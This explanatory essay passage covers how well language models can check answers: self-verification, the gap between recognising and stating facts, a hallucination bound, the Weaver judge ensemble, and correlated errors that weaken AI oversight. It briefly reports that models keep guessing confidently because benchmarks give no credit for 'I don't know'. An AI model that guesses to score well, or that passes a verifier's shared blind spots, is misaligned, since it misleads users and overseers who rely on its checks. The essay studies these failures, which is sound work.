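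Newer models gain less from checking themselves. Lu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 improved somewhat by filtering their own answers, but the reasoning models Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 hardly improved. One likely reason is that reasoning models already check their work as they write. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older families.

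This partly supports the general-improvement view, because checking inside the generator can lower *e* before anyone adds a verifier. But reasoning training also made both generations of Qwen more likely to accept their own wrong answers, even though it made them better at checking answers from other model families. The errors that survive a reasoning model's own checks are presumably the ones it is worst at detecting.

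Verification helped most with mathematics, sudoku and logic puzzles, and less with science exams and common-sense questions, where a verifier needs much the same knowledge as the generator.

Davidson and colleagues nevertheless found a gap between recognising facts and stating them. They trained eight small open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models could recognise a fact before they could state it, and they stayed better at recognising facts when training moved on to other material. With enough training, most models learned to do both and the gap closed.

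GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, leading models of early 2026, showed the same stages on real facts. They could neither state nor recognise the most obscure facts, and could do both with well-covered ones. In between, they were better at recognising facts than stating them. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. When checking scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones, an average of 84%. The 84% isn't directly comparable with the 50%, because a coin flip would get half of the checking questions right. On a scale where guessing is 0 and perfection is 1, its checking accuracy is 0.68, still higher than the 0.50 for stating scores.

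This doesn't necessarily contradict Song and colleagues, who used the models' own mistakes, whereas Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong scores themselves. A model that misremembers a score will tend to both give the wrong score and accept it when checking. GPT 5.4 could therefore help two people settle an argument about a game and still be poor at checking its own answer.

More reasoning effort didn't close the factual gap, and it made GPT 5.4 more likely to accept both right and wrong statements. When Davidson and colleagues replaced one of the invented facts with a new version, the small models stated the new answer but still accepted the old one. A checker with this weakness would approve outdated information.

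### What judging errors imply about generating them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a link between the two abilities by turning a generator into a judge. If a question has |*E*| plausible wrong answers, the judge accepts any answer to which the model gives a probability above 1/|*E*|. They imagine testing it on a mixture, half of it valid answers from the training data and half wrong answers picked uniformly at random. Let err be the generator's error rate and err<sub>iiv</sub> the share of the mixture that the judge gets wrong (the subscript stands for "is it valid"). Then

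$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here |*V*| is the number of valid answers, and δ measures poor calibration as the difference between how often the model's own answers get a probability above the cut-off and how often the training answers do. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so |*V*|/|*E*| is 2/364, or about 0.5%. If a perfectly calibrated model misjudges 10% of the mixture, it must get at least about 19.5% of the birthdays wrong.

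The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, so real models may do worse. The bound is only informative if wrong answers greatly outnumber valid ones and δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is usually small after the initial training on text, but later training can change that, so they don't think hallucination is inevitable in finished chatbots. A program that answers from a fixed list and otherwise says "I don't know", for example, never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues think models keep guessing partly because of benchmarks, since nine of the ten they reviewed give no credit for "I don't know".

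The inequality implies that a calibrated model misjudges answers at most about half as often as it generates wrong ones. But the wrong answers it judges in the proof are chosen at random, and a model can reject most of those while still missing most of its own errors. Suppose a model gives 90% probability to one wrong birthday and spreads the rest evenly over the other dates. It would reject 363 of the 364 wrong dates, a detection rate of 99.7%. Yet it would accept the wrong date it writes 90% of the time, so it would detect only 10% of its own errors.

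For facts with no pattern, the proof also gives a minimum error rate that depends on the training data rather than on the model's size. If a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a calibrated model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The model can't fix this by checking its own answers, because it has no more information when it checks than when it answers.

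### Combining many weak judges

Several judges might do better than one unreliable judge. Weaver, a method from Saad-Falcon and colleagues, combines 33 reward models and prompted judges. A plain average would weight bad and good judges equally, and identifying the good ones would normally take many labelled answers. Weaver instead estimates each judge's accuracy mostly from how often the judges agree with one another.

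A simplified version with three judges shows how this works. Suppose each judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, and their mistakes are independent. If judges A and B have accuracies *a* and *b*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement} = ab + (1-a)(1-b) = \frac{1 + (2a-1)(2b-1)}{2}$$

If judges A and B agree 74% of the time, A and C 66%, and B and C 62%, the only better-than-chance accuracies that fit are 90% for A, 80% for B and 70% for C. This calculation requires no labelled answers. Weaver lets each judge's accuracy differ between right and wrong answers, so it also needs the share of answers that are right, which it estimates from labels for about 1% of the questions.

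For each question, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers, and Weaver picked the one most likely to be right.

| Benchmark | First answer | Majority vote | Weaver | At least one of 100 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 78.0% | 83.0% | 93.4% | 98.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.9% | 47.4% | 72.1% | 81.0% |
| MMLU College | 82.6% | 84.1% | 94.9% | 96.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 69.9% | 74.4% | 90.2% | 92.0% |

Saad-Falcon and colleagues call the difference between the last two columns the "generation-verification gap". It represents right answers that the model produced but Weaver failed to pick, so a large gap in their sense is bad.

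The gain on GPQA is the largest and the least certain. Iyengar's figure of about 43% for the same method is no better than the first answer's score in this table. The 72.1% is hard to rely on until someone explains the discrepancy, which may come from differences in how the method was run.

Weaver works only if right answers are reasonably common among the samples, which is why it did poorly on the AIMO 2024 competition problems. It also needs a few labelled questions from each new task. All four benchmarks have definite right answers, but before anyone could label 1% of a firm's legal opinions, they would have to agree on what makes an opinion right.

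The method also requires the judges' mistakes to be independent. If B and C share a misconception that raises their agreement from 62% to 72%, the same equations give an estimated accuracy of 91% for B and only 80% for A, so A loses influence even though it is the best judge.

### When generator and verifier fail together

Shared mistakes matter even with a single verifier. Suppose the verifier answers each question itself and accepts the generator's answer if the two match. It then misses an error only if it makes the same one:

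$$r = 1 - P(\text{verifier wrong} \mid \text{generator wrong}) \times P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{both wrong})$$

In both columns of the table below, each model is wrong on 20% of four-option questions.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier wrong when the generator is wrong | 20% | 70% |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 33% | 60% |
| Detection rate *r* | 93% | 58% |
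| False alarm rate *f* | 20% | 7.5% |
| Residual error | 2.0% | 10.2% |

The verifier with shared errors would look better to its users because it raises fewer false alarms, but five times as many of the answers it accepts are wrong.

The 60% figure comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. The rate was 60% across 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, where chance would give 33%, and 42% across 349 mostly smaller models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where chance would give 13%.

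More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues estimated from a regression that two HELM models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would share about 74% of their wrong answers. The effect was much smaller on the Hugging Face questions, where agreement rose from about 40% to 45%.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, using a measure called CAPA. As Kim and colleagues describe it, CAPA adjusts for the agreement expected between two models because both are accurate, and it uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its final choice.

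Nikhil Garg, a co-author of the study by Kim and colleagues, later helped to write a challenge to both results. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, point out that two unrelated models will fail together if some questions are simply harder. They modelled the chance that model *j* handles item *i* correctly as

$$P = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

where θ is the model's ability, *d* is how easy the item is, and *a* is how much ability matters for it. Each item is one answer option, so a tempting wrong option counts as a hard item. With this adjustment, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

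But Jo and colleagues estimate difficulty from the models themselves. When they used only OpenAI's models, the models' errors seemed uncorrelated, because any mistake they shared made the question look hard. When they added models from other companies, the correlation came back. They therefore can't say whether the HELM models are really independent or whether the whole group is so alike that this method misses the correlation. They also prove that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of shared errors.

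Models can make the same mistake because a question is hard and has a plausible wrong option, or because they learned the same misconception from shared training data. A verifier is equally likely to miss either kind of mistake. The cause matters for choosing a remedy, because a differently trained verifier could correct a shared misconception but might do no better on a hard question.

Later studies found shared errors in other kinds of work. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models classified how pairs of statements relate. The average correlation φ between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts *k* correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

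$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

By this measure, the nine judges are worth 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, but if their errors were independent, we would expect that to happen on fewer than one.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some correlation is unavoidable, because every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. But that would also affect human forecasters, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

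### Which remedies depend on the task

Using a verifier from another model family is the easiest remedy to apply across tasks, because it doesn't require the task to have any particular property. In tests by Lu and colleagues, verifiers accepted fewer wrong answers when the solutions they produced themselves were less similar to the generator's, which helps explain why this remedy works better than self-checking.

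But models from different developers can still make the same mistakes. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 models made rough numerical estimates and tended to err on the same items in the same direction. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) found shared blind spots across families, including in recent models such as GPT-5, and linked them to judges approving too many wrong answers. Paying for a better judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built for making decisions, and their errors stayed correlated even in each vendor's more expensive versions.

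Developers can also make a model express its answer in two different forms and compare them. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) did this with formal descriptions of what a program should do. When both descriptions were wrong, they had the same wrong meaning 25.2% of the time if written in the same formal language, and 21.9% if written in two languages designed to differ. On a second benchmark, the rate fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. The improvement is modest, and the method applies only to tasks that someone can state in a formal language.

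Tools and outside records make the verifier more independent of the generator. A test can fail wrong code however the model rates it, and the small judge in HalluHard could check much stronger models because it had the source text. But this makes checking depend on the task again, because somebody has to supply the tests or the sources. Davidson and colleagues add that models write a growing share of the material a search retrieves, so an outside record may contain the mistake it is supposed to catch.
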